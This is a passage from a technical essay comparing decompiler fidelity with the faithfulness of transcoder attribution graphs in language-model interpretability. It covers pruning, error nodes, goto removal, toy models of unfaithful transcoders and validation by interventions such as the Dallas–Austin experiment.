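| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score is 0.70 at the default setting and 0.87 with lighter pruning, so more than half of the 0.30 missing at the default probably comes from nodes the researchers removed rather than from what the transcoder failed to recover. A pruned graph's score reflects both losses, so a report should also give the score before pruning.

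Ameisen and colleagues chose their thresholds by hand, and other users may choose differently. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) introduce an open-source library for making these graphs in *circuit-tracer*, and an example in that paper keeps 95% of the edge influence. The library's PyPI page lists a default of 98%. To save memory, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* also limits attribution to the 7,500 most influential feature nodes before any pruning. Two graphs of the same prompt can therefore look different even if they use the same transcoder.

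Published diagrams often leave out even more. Ameisen and colleagues group related features into boxes and show only the parts of a graph they consider most interesting. They don't score these diagrams, because the diagrams omit necessary but unsurprising features, such as one for recognising that a prompt is a maths problem. A high score for the full graph therefore doesn't apply to the diagram drawn from it.

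### What error nodes may contain

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found a good deal of structure in an autoencoder's errors, so a researcher can't count on them to mostly cancel out as random noise might. A linear function of the original activation predicted about half of the error, and more than 90% of the error's size. The size of the error on a given token could therefore largely be predicted, but not its exact content.

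A predictable error can still be harmful. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (10, 4). If an autoencoder shrinks everything by 10%, its error is always a tenth of the activation, here (1, 0.4). If it instead reproduces the first coordinate but has no feature for the second, its error is (0, 4). A linear function of the activation can predict both errors exactly. Rescaling the output would fix the shrinkage, but the second error could mean that the autoencoder lacks an entire concept.

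Engels and colleagues also found that larger autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones. They suggest that the part of the error a linear function can't predict may be fundamentally different from the part it can. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the gaps in their graphs partly to having too few features for all the concepts a model might represent. Both explanations could be true, but if the autoencoder finding also holds for transcoders, a larger transcoder may not help much on a prompt where the current one fails badly.

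The post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* examines what these errors do in the network. One way to investigate this for a particular prompt would be to leave out the error correction at one layer and run the rest of the model normally. If the answer changes, that layer's error contained something the answer depended on. If the answer stays the same, the error may be unimportant for it, or another layer may have compensated for the loss.

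Error nodes might also help detect the model's own mistakes. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trains a classifier to judge whether a step in a model's reasoning is correct. Its inputs include the total and average influence of the error nodes, as well as the number of active features and the model's uncertainty about the next token. But a large error share is direct evidence only about the transcoder, because a model can reach a right answer by a computation that the transcoder misses, or a wrong answer by one that the transcoder reproduces well.

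### Errors that leave no mark

Error nodes measure a numerical difference, so they can't show that a researcher has misunderstood a feature. The completeness and replacement scores can't show this either, because they are the same whatever label the researcher chooses. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, they at first took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", when it actually responded to one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but the wrong one also predicts a response to 17 + 28. They could check such labels by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, but there is no such complete list of inputs for a feature related to refusals.

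A graph can also omit part of the mechanism without showing an error. Ameisen and colleagues describe a sentence that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model correctly predicts "Sally", and the graph traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because the word before it was also "Aunt". That step is in the attention pattern, which the local replacement model freezes, so no error node marks the gap.

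*Inactive features* are also missing from the graph by default. In their work on hallucination, Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher needs to know that these features are off. To see this, the researchers had to compare the graph with one for an invented name, "Michael Batkin".

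Even a graph with no errors could be misleading. If a transcoder matched every MLP perfectly on a prompt, all the error nodes would be zero, and both scores would be 1 before pruning. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a transcoder with no error on its training text could still have learned a different function from the original's, and that the difference would show only on unfamiliar inputs. Decompiled code that compiles without a warning can be wrong in the same way. In the JADX version of `setServer`, a missing prefix made the method check the wrong variable.

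## Checking whether the structure matches as well as the behaviour

A reconstruction can give the right output on every input and still be organised differently from the original. Decompiled code may arrange its loops and conditions differently from the programmer's source code, and a replacement model may reach its answer through steps that the network doesn't take. Tests and equivalence proofs usually compare behaviour, so they can miss these differences.

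### Removing every goto

Many decompilers print a `goto` statement, which makes the program jump to a labelled line, when part of the control-flow graph fits none of their patterns. In *No More Gotos* (2015), Yakdan, Eschweiler and colleagues wanted to eliminate these statements because they make code hard to follow. The Hex-Rays decompiler printed 1,571 of them for one sample of the Zeus malware, about one in every 32 lines.

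Their decompiler, DREAM, works out the condition under which the program reaches each block of code. If $c(v)$ is the condition for reaching block $v$, and $t(v,n)$ is the condition for going straight from $v$ to $n$, then in code without loops

$$c(n) = \bigvee_{v} \big(c(v) \wedge t(v,n)\big),$$

where $v$ runs over the blocks that lead directly to $n$. The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", and $\bigvee$ joins the alternatives with "or". DREAM can then print the blocks in order, each inside an `if` with its own condition, and combine blocks with opposite conditions into `if`-`else` pairs. It doesn't need a list of patterns, so it can always avoid a `goto`.

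Yakdan and colleagues tested this step alone by applying it to the source code of GNU Coreutils instead of to binaries. They restructured 1,530 functions and put them back into the programs, which then passed all of the project's tests. The new functions had none of the 129 gotos in the originals, a structural difference that the tests did not detect.

Basque, Bajaj and colleagues (2024), in *Ahoy SAILR! There is No Need to DREAM of C*, argue that a decompiler should keep the programmer's gotos and remove only those that result from compilation. They count 3,754 gotos in version 6.1 of the Linux kernel. A simplified version of their main example looks like this:

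```c
if (ready && fast) {
    finish();
    if (mode == STOP)
        goto done;
    start_next();
}
refresh();
if (fast)
    unlock();
done:
report();
```

From the optimised binary, DREAM's method would give something like this:

```c
if (ready && fast) {
    finish();
    if (mode != STOP) {
        start_next();
        refresh();
    }
}
if (!ready || !fast)
    refresh();
if (fast && (!ready || mode != STOP))
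    unlock();
report();
```

Both versions make the same calls in the same order whatever the values of `ready`, `fast` and `mode`. The second call to `refresh` comes from an optimisation called jump threading. If the program has just found that `fast` is true, it doesn't need to test `fast` again, so the compiler copies `refresh()` into the first branch and jumps from there straight to `unlock()`. DREAM keeps the copy and replaces the jumps with longer conditions. A reader can easily see in the source that `STOP` skips the remaining work, but has to compare several conditions to see this in the reconstruction.

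### Undoing compiler optimisations

Basque and colleagues traced the gotos in Hex-Rays's output to particular GCC optimisations by turning them off one after another. On part of Coreutils, Hex-Rays printed 3,002 gotos at first and 2,121 once jump threading was off. Some other optimisations do the reverse of jump threading by merging repeated code, such as several identical `return` statements, into a single copy that different parts of the function jump to.

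Their decompiler, SAILR, looks for signs of both changes around each `goto`. It merges statements that the compiler seems to have duplicated, adding a condition if needed to preserve the behaviour, and copies merged statements back to where they probably came from. On their version of the example above, SAILR printed one `goto`, as in the source, while Phoenix printed three. SAILR can also be wrong about what the compiler did, and may merge lines that a programmer deliberately wrote twice.

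The study measured closeness to the source by graph edit distance, the smallest number of changes (such as adding or deleting a block or a jump) that turns one control-flow graph into another. Computing this distance exactly takes too long for functions with more than about 12 blocks, so the study estimated it by splitting each graph into regions. The results cover 7,355 functions from 26 Debian packages.

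| | Gotos | Boolean operators | Function calls | Average distance | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1,367 | 6,180 | 53,995 | 0 | 0 |
| SAILR | 2,673 | 3,980 | 52,558 | 22.6 | 8 |
| Hex-Rays | 6,115 | 4,279 | 52,508 | 22.5 | 8 |
| Ghidra | 6,575 | 4,850 | 53,202 | 25.5 | 7 |
| Phoenix | 8,497 | 2,685 | 51,167 | 22.6 | 8 |
| DREAM | 0 | 43,661 | 51,204 | 46.0 | 10 |
| rev.ng | 0 | 2,003 | 166,798 | 71.3 | 8 |

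DREAM and rev.ng both avoid gotos completely, but at different costs. DREAM's output has seven times as many Boolean operators as the source, because it repeats conditions. The output of rev.ng has three times as many function calls, because it repeats whole blocks of code. (Basque and colleagues had to reimplement Phoenix, DREAM and rev.ng's method, so the original tools might score somewhat differently.)

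The evidence for SAILR is more mixed. It produced fewer than half as many gotos as Hex-Rays, but its average distance from the source was no better. Phoenix matched SAILR's average with three times as many gotos. Either removing the extra gotos does little for the overall structure, or the estimated distance isn't sensitive enough to show the improvement. The estimate can be poor; for one large function it was 306, when the exact distance was 4. The tools' medians are much closer together than their averages, so a minority of functions must account for most of the difference between tools.

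*SoK: No Goto, No Cry?* (Behner, Enders and Padilla, 2025) concludes that every method of recovering control flow involves trade-offs. When part of the control-flow graph has no natural equivalent in C, the decompiler must print a `goto`, duplicate code, duplicate conditions, or add variables that record which path the program took. Counting gotos measures only one of these drawbacks.

### Differences that control flow doesn't show

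A decompiled function can have the same loops and conditions as the source and still differ greatly from it in other ways. The taxonomy by Dramko and colleagues, which has 52 labels in 15 main categories, covers these differences too. For example, a programmer might write `current->next` to follow a link in a list, and the decompiler might print `*((_QWORD *)(v5 + 8))`, which reads the same eight bytes. Other categories cover constants that had names in the source, library functions that the compiler expanded in place, and variables that the decompiler invented.

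They applied the labels to 25 functions, each decompiled by four tools. The table shows how often some of the issues occurred.

| | Hex-Rays | Ghidra | RetDec | angr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record field shown as pointer arithmetic | 20 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Record field shown as an array element | 8 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Extra variable | 14 | 16 | 24 | 16 |
| Expression with a different meaning | 9 | 2 | 28 | 52 |
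| Return value added to a function that has none | 11 | 0 | 12 | 5 |

The top three rows are readability issues and the bottom two are correctness issues. The tools look fairly similar on readability, but their counts of expressions with a different meaning range from 2 to 52. A single fidelity score summed over all the rows would hide this difference, which is the one that matters most to a security analyst. Twenty-five functions are too few to rank the tools in general. The labels seem fairly reliable, since different people mostly agreed on which lines had issues (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 after revisions), though they agreed less on rare issues.

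Ghidra's zero in the bottom row shows how a decompiler can get closer to the source by guessing. The machine code doesn't show whether the programmer wrote a return value that no caller uses, and Ghidra appears to leave such values out. Dramko and colleagues checked this rule against the source code of real projects and found it right about 76% of the time. When it's wrong, Ghidra leaves out a return value that the programmer wrote, as happened once in the sample.

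### Matching decompilation

Matching decompilation aims for the byte-for-byte standard described in the first section. People who do this by hand have to identify the compiler, its version and its settings. They write a function in C, compile it, compare the result with the original instruction by instruction, and adjust the source until nothing differs. The adjustments may be as small as changing a type or swapping two statements.

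A byte-for-byte match guarantees identical behaviour, and working towards one also tends to bring the structure closer to the source. Basque and colleagues studied 30 people's attempts to match one small program in an earlier study, Decomperson. As the bytes of their attempts got closer to the target, the average edit distance between the control flow of the attempts and that of the source fell from about 11 to 2 or less. Because this result comes from a single small program, it doesn't show how strong the link is in general.

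Even a perfect match leaves the names open. Suppose the original source contains

```c
if (failed_logins > 3)
    lock_account(user);
```

and someone reconstructs it as

```c
if (v1 > 3)
    sub_4010(v2);
```

Once the developer has removed names and debugging information from the binary, both versions can compile to the same bytes. So can a version with misleading names, such as `retries` for the variable and `close_connection` for the function. Dramko and colleagues point out that a programmer can rename a variable without affecting the executable, and that several different source programs can compile to the same one. A match also can't show what the programmer meant by the 3, or whether they should have written `>=`. Working out the intent takes other evidence, such as what the called function does and where the value comes from.

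Transcoders have no equivalent of recompiling. Researchers can't turn a set of features back into the original network's weights and check that they match, so they need another standard to test the structure. They can start with a toy network whose mechanism they already know.

### A transcoder that memorises an input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a network that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs with two ReLU neurons:

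$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

If $x_i$ is −0.4, the neurons contribute 0 and 0.4. Each input in the training data was either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly the same features as the network's own neurons.

Olah then repeated one input many times in the transcoder's training data: $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. When this input made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that adds

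$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output, where $\lambda$ and $b$ are numbers set by training. Take $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. On the repeated input, $p \cdot x$ is 3, so the feature's activation is 1 and it outputs $(1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, which is correct. An input with a single 1 gives an activation of 0.

The memorising feature does the work of three ordinary ones on the repeated input, so it lowers the sparsity penalty. The three ordinary features had shifted so that they no longer responded to that input. But the network has no special treatment of $p$. It handles each input number separately, and the transcoder had learned something from the data that wasn't in the network. (A language model may well memorise some text, and in that case a memorising feature could be accurate.)

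Output error can't reveal the problem at $p$, because the output there is right. The *Jacobian*, a matrix that shows how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, can. For the three inputs that equal 1, the Jacobians at $p$ in this example are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

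Lowering $x_1$ from 1 to 0.9 lowers only $y_1$ in the network, but it lowers all three outputs in the transcoder because they all come from the same feature.

Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two matrices:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2,$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Here it is 6, from the six entries off the diagonal. Computing full Jacobians would be very expensive for a large model, but multiplying both by the same random vector and comparing the results gives an estimate that is right on average and much cheaper.

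The penalty removed the memorising feature, although the features for the three repeated inputs remained slightly inaccurate. Olah also notes that training can get round the penalty by using a feature with large weights and a very negative bias. Such a feature can change the Jacobian a lot while hardly activating, so it adds little to the sparsity loss. In a real model, matching the Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable. If the network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also help to represent other concepts, its Jacobian will contain side effects that a good explanation should leave out. Olah presents this work as very preliminary, and the experiment shows only that the penalty can work in a toy problem.

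He also argues that ordinary transcoders can't differ too much from the network's own structure, because each one has to reproduce the network's state after a single layer. This is somewhat as two sorting programs would probably have to use the same algorithm if their memory had to match after every step. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom, because it can use features from an earlier layer to compute a later layer's output.

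### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

A group of researchers tested what a CLT does with this freedom by setting the weights of a small network by hand. The network computes `(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)`, which is true when `a` differs from `b` and `c` differs from `d`. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons,

$$\begin{aligned} e &= \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), & f &= \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1),\\ g &= \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), & h &= \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1), \end{aligned}$$

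and the second layer has one:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1).$$

If $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = -1$ and $d = 1$, then $e$ and $h$ are 1, $f$ and $g$ are 0, and $i$ is 1. If only one pair differs, the four values add up to 1 and $i$ is 0.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features ever activated. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer. An attribution graph from this CLT would show the inputs leading straight to the answer, although the network's second neuron can only use $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network also matched every output, and their second-layer features did read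 those four values.

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the length of the single vector formed by concatenating a feature's decoder vectors. Suppose each decoder vector has length 1, each activation is 1 and the constant $c$ in the penalty is 1. Two features that each write to one layer add a total of $2\tanh(1) \approx 1.52$ to the penalty, while a single feature that writes to both layers adds $\tanh(\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.89$. Penalizing each decoder vector separately would remove much of this advantage. The researchers proposed this change but hadn't tested it, and a commenter who tried it on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers.

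Another commenter objected that the toy model didn't show any input on which the CLT gives the wrong output. In his view, an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new kinds of input, and he suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. A hand-written shortcut can fail on such values. The feature $\text{ReLU}(a - b - c + d - 3)$ is 1 for the combination worked through above and 0 for the other 15, and the sum of four such features gives the right answer on all 16 inputs. But when $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, all four features are 0, so the shortcut gives 0. In the network, $e$ is 2, so $i$ is 1. The trained CLT may have used different weights, so this doesn't show how it would behave.

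The researchers replied that faithfulness is a stronger requirement than agreement on new inputs. Two programs could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would always match, but a description of how one works would be wrong for the other. The commenter answered that he would care about such a difference only if it led to wrong predictions.

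### Signs of the same problem in language models

The researchers then looked for this effect, which they call depth collapse, in GPT-2. They trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on 100 million tokens of web text, with otherwise matching setups. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the number was similar across layers in the per-layer transcoders. Both were trained to reproduce the same network's computations, so the difference comes from the CLT's design or training and not from GPT-2's activations alone.

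The comparison for Gemma 2 2B used attribution graphs from existing transcoders. With per-layer transcoders, contributions to the predicted token built up steadily from layer to layer. With a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), nearly all the contributions came from features in the first two layers. This comparison is less well controlled because different groups trained the two sets of transcoders.

The choice between a per-layer graph and a CLT graph can change the explanation of a prediction. For example, Gemma 2 2B correctly predicts "sell" in the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that gives permission to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies. The per-layer graph traces this partly to general features for lists of present-tense verbs, along with some features specific to the licence. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb features and connects the answer mainly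 to early features for individual words, which suggests that the model memorised the text.

The verb features don't seem to be specific to the licence. They activated on 11 of 20 other prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling" in the real licence and pushed predictions towards similar forms, such as "publishing" and "printing", in a made-up licence. These results favour the per-layer explanation, but nobody knows the true mechanism. The researchers acknowledge that the CLT could be right about the memorised text and the per-layer transcoders wrong.

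### Features that match single neurons

If a transcoder's features reflect the network's mechanism, a second transcoder trained on the same network from a different random starting point should learn the same features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tests this and finds that the features most likely to recur are those that closely match a single neuron. The encoder vector of such a *neuron feature* points in nearly the same direction as the neuron's input weights, and its decoder vector points in nearly the same direction as the neuron's output weights. In 13 public transcoders, neuron features are a minority of the features but typically account for around half of all activations in the later layers.

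For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in the random seed. The percentages below are calculated from their rounded counts.

| Features in the transcoder | Found again with another seed | Share of these that are neuron features | Neuron features found again | Other features found again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% | 94% | 9% |
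| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% | 91% | 1% |

Neuron features nearly always recurred, while other features rarely did. Stability isn't limited to neuron features, though, because slightly more than half of the recurring features in the largest transcoder, about 11,500, didn't match any individual neuron. A low recurrence rate may also partly reflect features that never activate and so keep their random starting values.

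The researchers also compared Jacobians, using a similarity score that is 1 for matrices with the same pattern and 0 for unrelated ones. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3 against the original layer. Its neuron features alone scored about the same, and the other features scored only about 0.05. This gap is partly due to the definition of a neuron feature, since a feature with nearly the same input and output directions as a neuron will contribute nearly the same pattern to the Jacobian. If Olah is right that spreading concepts over many neurons blurs the Jacobian, features with low scores may still be meaningful, but 0.3 is still low for the transcoder as a whole.

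The encoder vectors' starting values can change the learned features a great deal without making the reconstruction much worse. Starting the vectors near neuron directions instead of random ones raised the share that at least roughly matched a neuron (a cosine similarity above 0.5) from 11% to 92%. Reconstruction error is therefore little help in deciding which set of features describes the network's real steps.

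Transcoders do find some useful things that single neurons don't show. For 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases, a transcoder had a feature that activated most strongly on the phrase, while even the best neuron almost never did. The researchers are unsure whether the network uses such features. They have only a preliminary result for cross-layer transcoders, from two models, in which features that wrote more to later layers looked less like any single neuron. This fits the idea that cross-layer features skip steps, but even an accurate feature would be expected to look less like one neuron if it combined the work of several layers.

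### Why structure matters more for a network

For most security questions about a binary, equal behaviour is enough. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a particular message can make a program skip its call to `unlock()`. The analyst would find the same answer in the source code and in DREAM's version, but the time needed and the risk of a mistake would differ. Equal behaviour is not enough for questions about running time, which depends on the steps the program takes, as the summing function in the first section showed. An investigator trying to identify the author of some malware may also be interested in the structure itself.

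An attribution graph is a claim about structure. Researchers build a replacement model to learn how a network gets its answer, since they can find out what it outputs by running it. Matching the output therefore doesn't make up for getting the steps wrong. In the licence example, both graphs account for the prediction "sell", but an auditor would get opposite answers from them about whether the model recites licences from memory or applies a general rule.

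This asymmetry is an inference not stated in either field's literature, but Olah makes a related distinction within interpretability. An unnecessarily complicated explanation takes more of the reader's time, while one with the wrong mechanism undermines the reason for having an explanation. DREAM's extra conditions are a problem of complexity, and the CLT's missing second layer is a problem of mechanism.

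The commenter's objection is partly right, because someone who only wanted to predict outputs could use either of two mechanisms that agreed on every possible input. But nobody can check every input to a language model, and safety researchers study mechanisms largely to predict what a model will do on inputs they haven't tried. Some uses also depend directly on the intermediate steps. For example, a developer who wanted to monitor the Boolean network for when `a` and `b` differ could wrongly conclude from the CLT graph that the second layer doesn't use that information.

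A reviewer who doesn't know the true mechanism can still look for warning signs by checking whether a second training run finds the features that the explanation depends on, whether per-layer and cross-layer transcoders lead to the same explanation, and whether the active features are concentrated in the earliest layers. These checks can't confirm that a graph is right, because two transcoders can share the same mistake. To confirm it, the researcher has to change an intermediate step in the original network and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

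## Confirming a finding on the original binary or network

Decompiled code and attribution graphs help people form hypotheses about the original binary or network, which they can then test on the original. For a binary, they do this by running the program with the input that should trigger the predicted behaviour.

### Watching the real program run

Take the wrong comparison that Zou and colleagues found in Ghidra's output, with −128 in place of 128. Someone who read only the C would conclude that the code inside the branch never runs. An analyst could find the error by hand with a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and shows its registers and memory:

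1. Find the machine instructions that correspond to the decompiled `if`.
2. Write down what the C implies. Here, no input should reach the branch.
3. Set a breakpoint on the first instruction inside the branch, so that the debugger pauses the program if it gets there.
4. Run the program and type any letter.

The program pauses at the breakpoint, so the decompiled condition must be wrong.

Running the original is worthwhile even when the decompiled code seems safe. For 25 vulnerable functions, an input that crashed the original did not crash LLM4Decompile's version, so running that input on the original would have revealed the vulnerability.

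In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes* (2019), Votipka, Rabin and colleagues interviewed 16 experienced analysts as they retraced a recent piece of work. The analysts usually began with an overview of the program, scanned the parts that looked important, and then ran small experiments to answer specific questions. They mostly read code in the first two phases and ran it in the third.

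| What the analysts did | Number out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Switched between reading code and running it | 14 |
| Ran the program under chosen conditions to test a hypothesis | 13 |
| Used a debugger | 12 |
| Used a decompiler to make the code easier to read | 9 |
| Rewrote part of the program to compare its output with the original's | 8 |
| Switched to a more or less detailed view of the code to verify a result | 5 |

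These counts are minimums, since an analyst may have done something without mentioning it. The sample is also too small to show how common each habit is among analysts in general. A larger study, *RE-mind* (2022), recorded 72 people at work, but their task involved only reading disassembled code, so it can't show how often people check their reading by running the program.

One of the 16 analysts, who worked mainly in Hex-Rays, said it "is only wrong in specific ways". He recalled often seeing what looked like an infinite loop in its output, realising that no programmer would have written it, and attributing it to a decompiler bug. This is a general recollection, not a documented case. His account suggests a weakness in relying on experience, because an analyst who checks only code that looks strange will miss errors that look normal.

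Analysts sometimes skip running a program to check a finding because it takes too much work. One analyst studying software from a cheap camera read the disassembly instead, because setting up an emulator would have taken too long. Nine of the 16 analysts that Votipka and colleagues studied read code line by line when other methods took too much effort, though the researchers saw nobody read more than 50 lines this way.

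Sometimes the analyst has to alter the program before running it. Malware may check for a debugger and behave harmlessly if it finds one, so one analyst changed the program to make that check always return false. Watching the altered program shows what the malware does once it passes the check, but not which conditions would let the unaltered version get that far.

### Changing a feature in the original network

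For a network, the equivalent of a debugger experiment is an intervention on a feature. Ameisen and colleagues use the transcoder to decide what to change, but make the change in the original model:

1. Run the original on the prompt, and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a feature, or a group of features with similar roles, and a range of layers.
3. In each of those layers, replace the MLP output $y^\ell$ with

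$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M-1)\,a\,W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell},$$

where $a$ is the feature's activation, $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$ is its decoder vector for that layer, and $M$ is the strength of the intervention. Setting $M$ to 0 removes the feature's contribution, and setting it to −1 reverses it.

4. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these new values, keep attention at its recorded values, and let the later layers run normally.
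5. Compare the later features and the final prediction with those from the first run.

Holding the outputs fixed prevents double counting. Suppose a cross-layer feature adds 1 to the output of layer 2 and 0.5 to the output of layer 3, because layer 3 of the original network adds half of layer 2's output. If the researcher subtracts 1 at layer 2 and lets the network run, layer 3's output already falls by 0.5. Subtracting the transcoder's 0.5 too would make it fall by 1, twice the correct amount.

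With attention frozen, suppressing feature A changes the input to a later feature B through nearly the same calculation that produced the graph's edge from A to B. B's activation is therefore almost bound to fall, so the fall is weak evidence for the graph. Checking whether the fall in B then changes feature C and the model's answer is more informative, because that depends on how the original layers respond.

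### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

In the attribution graph, one path between groups of features ran from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", and another ran from "capital" to "say a capital" to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues chose and labeled the groups before measuring the effects of any intervention, then suppressed each group in the original model.

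| Group suppressed | Groups that weakened | Group that hardly changed |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas, say Austin | say a capital |
| Capital | say a capital, say Austin | Texas |

The right-hand column is a useful control because if suppressing features had only disrupted the model, both paths would probably have weakened each time. The answers also changed in ways that fit the suppressed feature. With "Dallas" suppressed, the model output other state capitals, and with "say a capital" suppressed, it output answers that weren't capitals.

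The researchers also ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model output "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than suppression alone, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from producing "Austin", but few would make it produce the capital of California.

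When the replacement wasn't a US state, the researchers had to activate some of these features more strongly to change the answer. They suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the steps the model was using.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat the Dallas experiment as the best available standard for testing an explanation, because the result comes from the original model and could have contradicted the graph. They add that the features the experiment changes belong to the transcoder, so the test is only partly independent of it.

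The swap also leaves some doubt about what the California features do. They might supply the state to a general step that finds capitals, or they might directly promote words associated with California, including "Sacramento". One test would be to make the same swap in a prompt that asks for the largest city in the state containing Dallas. An answer of "Los Angeles" would favour the first explanation, while "Sacramento" would suggest the second.

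### How well graphs predict the effects of interventions

The Dallas experiment is a single success, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph in turn and measured how much every later feature changed. These changes had an average Spearman rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean unrelated ones.

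This is good evidence that influential features in the graph tend to matter in the original. But a correlation of 0.72 accounts for only about half the variation in the ranks ($0.72^2 \approx 0.52$). The test also did not distinguish positive effects from negative ones. Since direct effects are nearly guaranteed, some of the agreement probably comes from the method itself. Reporting the correlation separately for pairs of features connected only through other features would show how much.

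Another test made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared the resulting changes in their internal states. One layer later, the cosine similarity between these changes was about 0.8, and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. For example, if the original's state changes by (1, 0) and the replacement's by (0.8, 0.6), both changes have length 1, their cosine similarity is 0.8, and the squared error is $0.2^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.4$. The reported figures are therefore consistent with the replacement getting the size of a change about right but its direction wrong by roughly 37 degrees.

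The local replacement model agreed less with the original in later layers. Errors in direction grew gradually, but errors in size could become extreme, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect normalisation is the cause, because it rescales the residual stream after a change in the original but stays frozen in the local replacement model. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results for direction. A graph therefore predicts the effects of an intervention a few layers later more reliably than it predicts an early feature's effect on the final answer.

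These results seem to conflict with experiments like the Dallas one, in which an early feature changed the answer as expected. Part of the explanation may be that those experiments were an easier test. One can predict that a group of features will weaken and that "Austin" will become less likely without accurately predicting every number in the residual stream.

### Weaknesses of the validation experiments

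Ameisen and colleagues describe their own validation as very coarse. They usually change several features at once, so a successful result doesn't confirm the role of each one. One feature in a group of six, for example, could cause nearly all of the effect. Grouping is still reasonable when several features each carry part of the same concept. The researcher can test for a dominant feature by suppressing the features one at a time.

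They also mainly check the direction of an effect. Suppose a graph predicts that suppressing a feature will lower a token's score by 3, but it falls by only 0.2. The predicted direction is right, but the graph leaves out most of what happens in the original.

A more serious concern is that they try several layer ranges and use the one with the largest effect. If a feature had no real effect and the measurements at ten layers were independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the largest of the ten would average about 1.5. The researcher has to choose some range, because holding MLP outputs fixed blocks indirect effects within it, but can often make that choice from the graph. In the example where the model completes an acronym with "DAG", the "Analytics" features mostly act through features in layer 13 and later, so their effect should level off before layer 13 and shrink if the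 range extends further. Checking for that pattern is a better test than searching for the largest effect.

The strength of the intervention raises a similar problem. Setting a feature to zero often isn't enough to change the model's answer, so the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its original value. In the acronym example, reversing the single "say _A" feature had little effect on the answer, but multiplying it by −5 did change it. The researchers think strong interventions are necessary because the transcoder captures only part of each mechanism. That is plausible, but pushing a feature far beyond its normal range may also have effects that never occur in ordinary use. Similarly, using a debugger to force a program into a branch shows what the code there does, but not whether any input can reach it.

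### Testing the method on a known mechanism

Researchers can also judge attribution graphs by applying them to a mechanism already studied by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this for GPT-2 Small and prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". A sensible completion is a two-digit number greater than 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

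Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features, made a graph for the 1711 prompt, and selected the features that most influenced the ten most likely answers. The researchers then varied the starting year and calculated how strongly each feature promoted every possible ending year.

The researchers recovered several relevant features without the laborious experiments of the original study. The feature that contributed most to the answer "18" tends to activate in lists of dates just before a later year, even when one of the dates is in Roman numerals. Another activates before larger numbers of many kinds, including prices and percentages.

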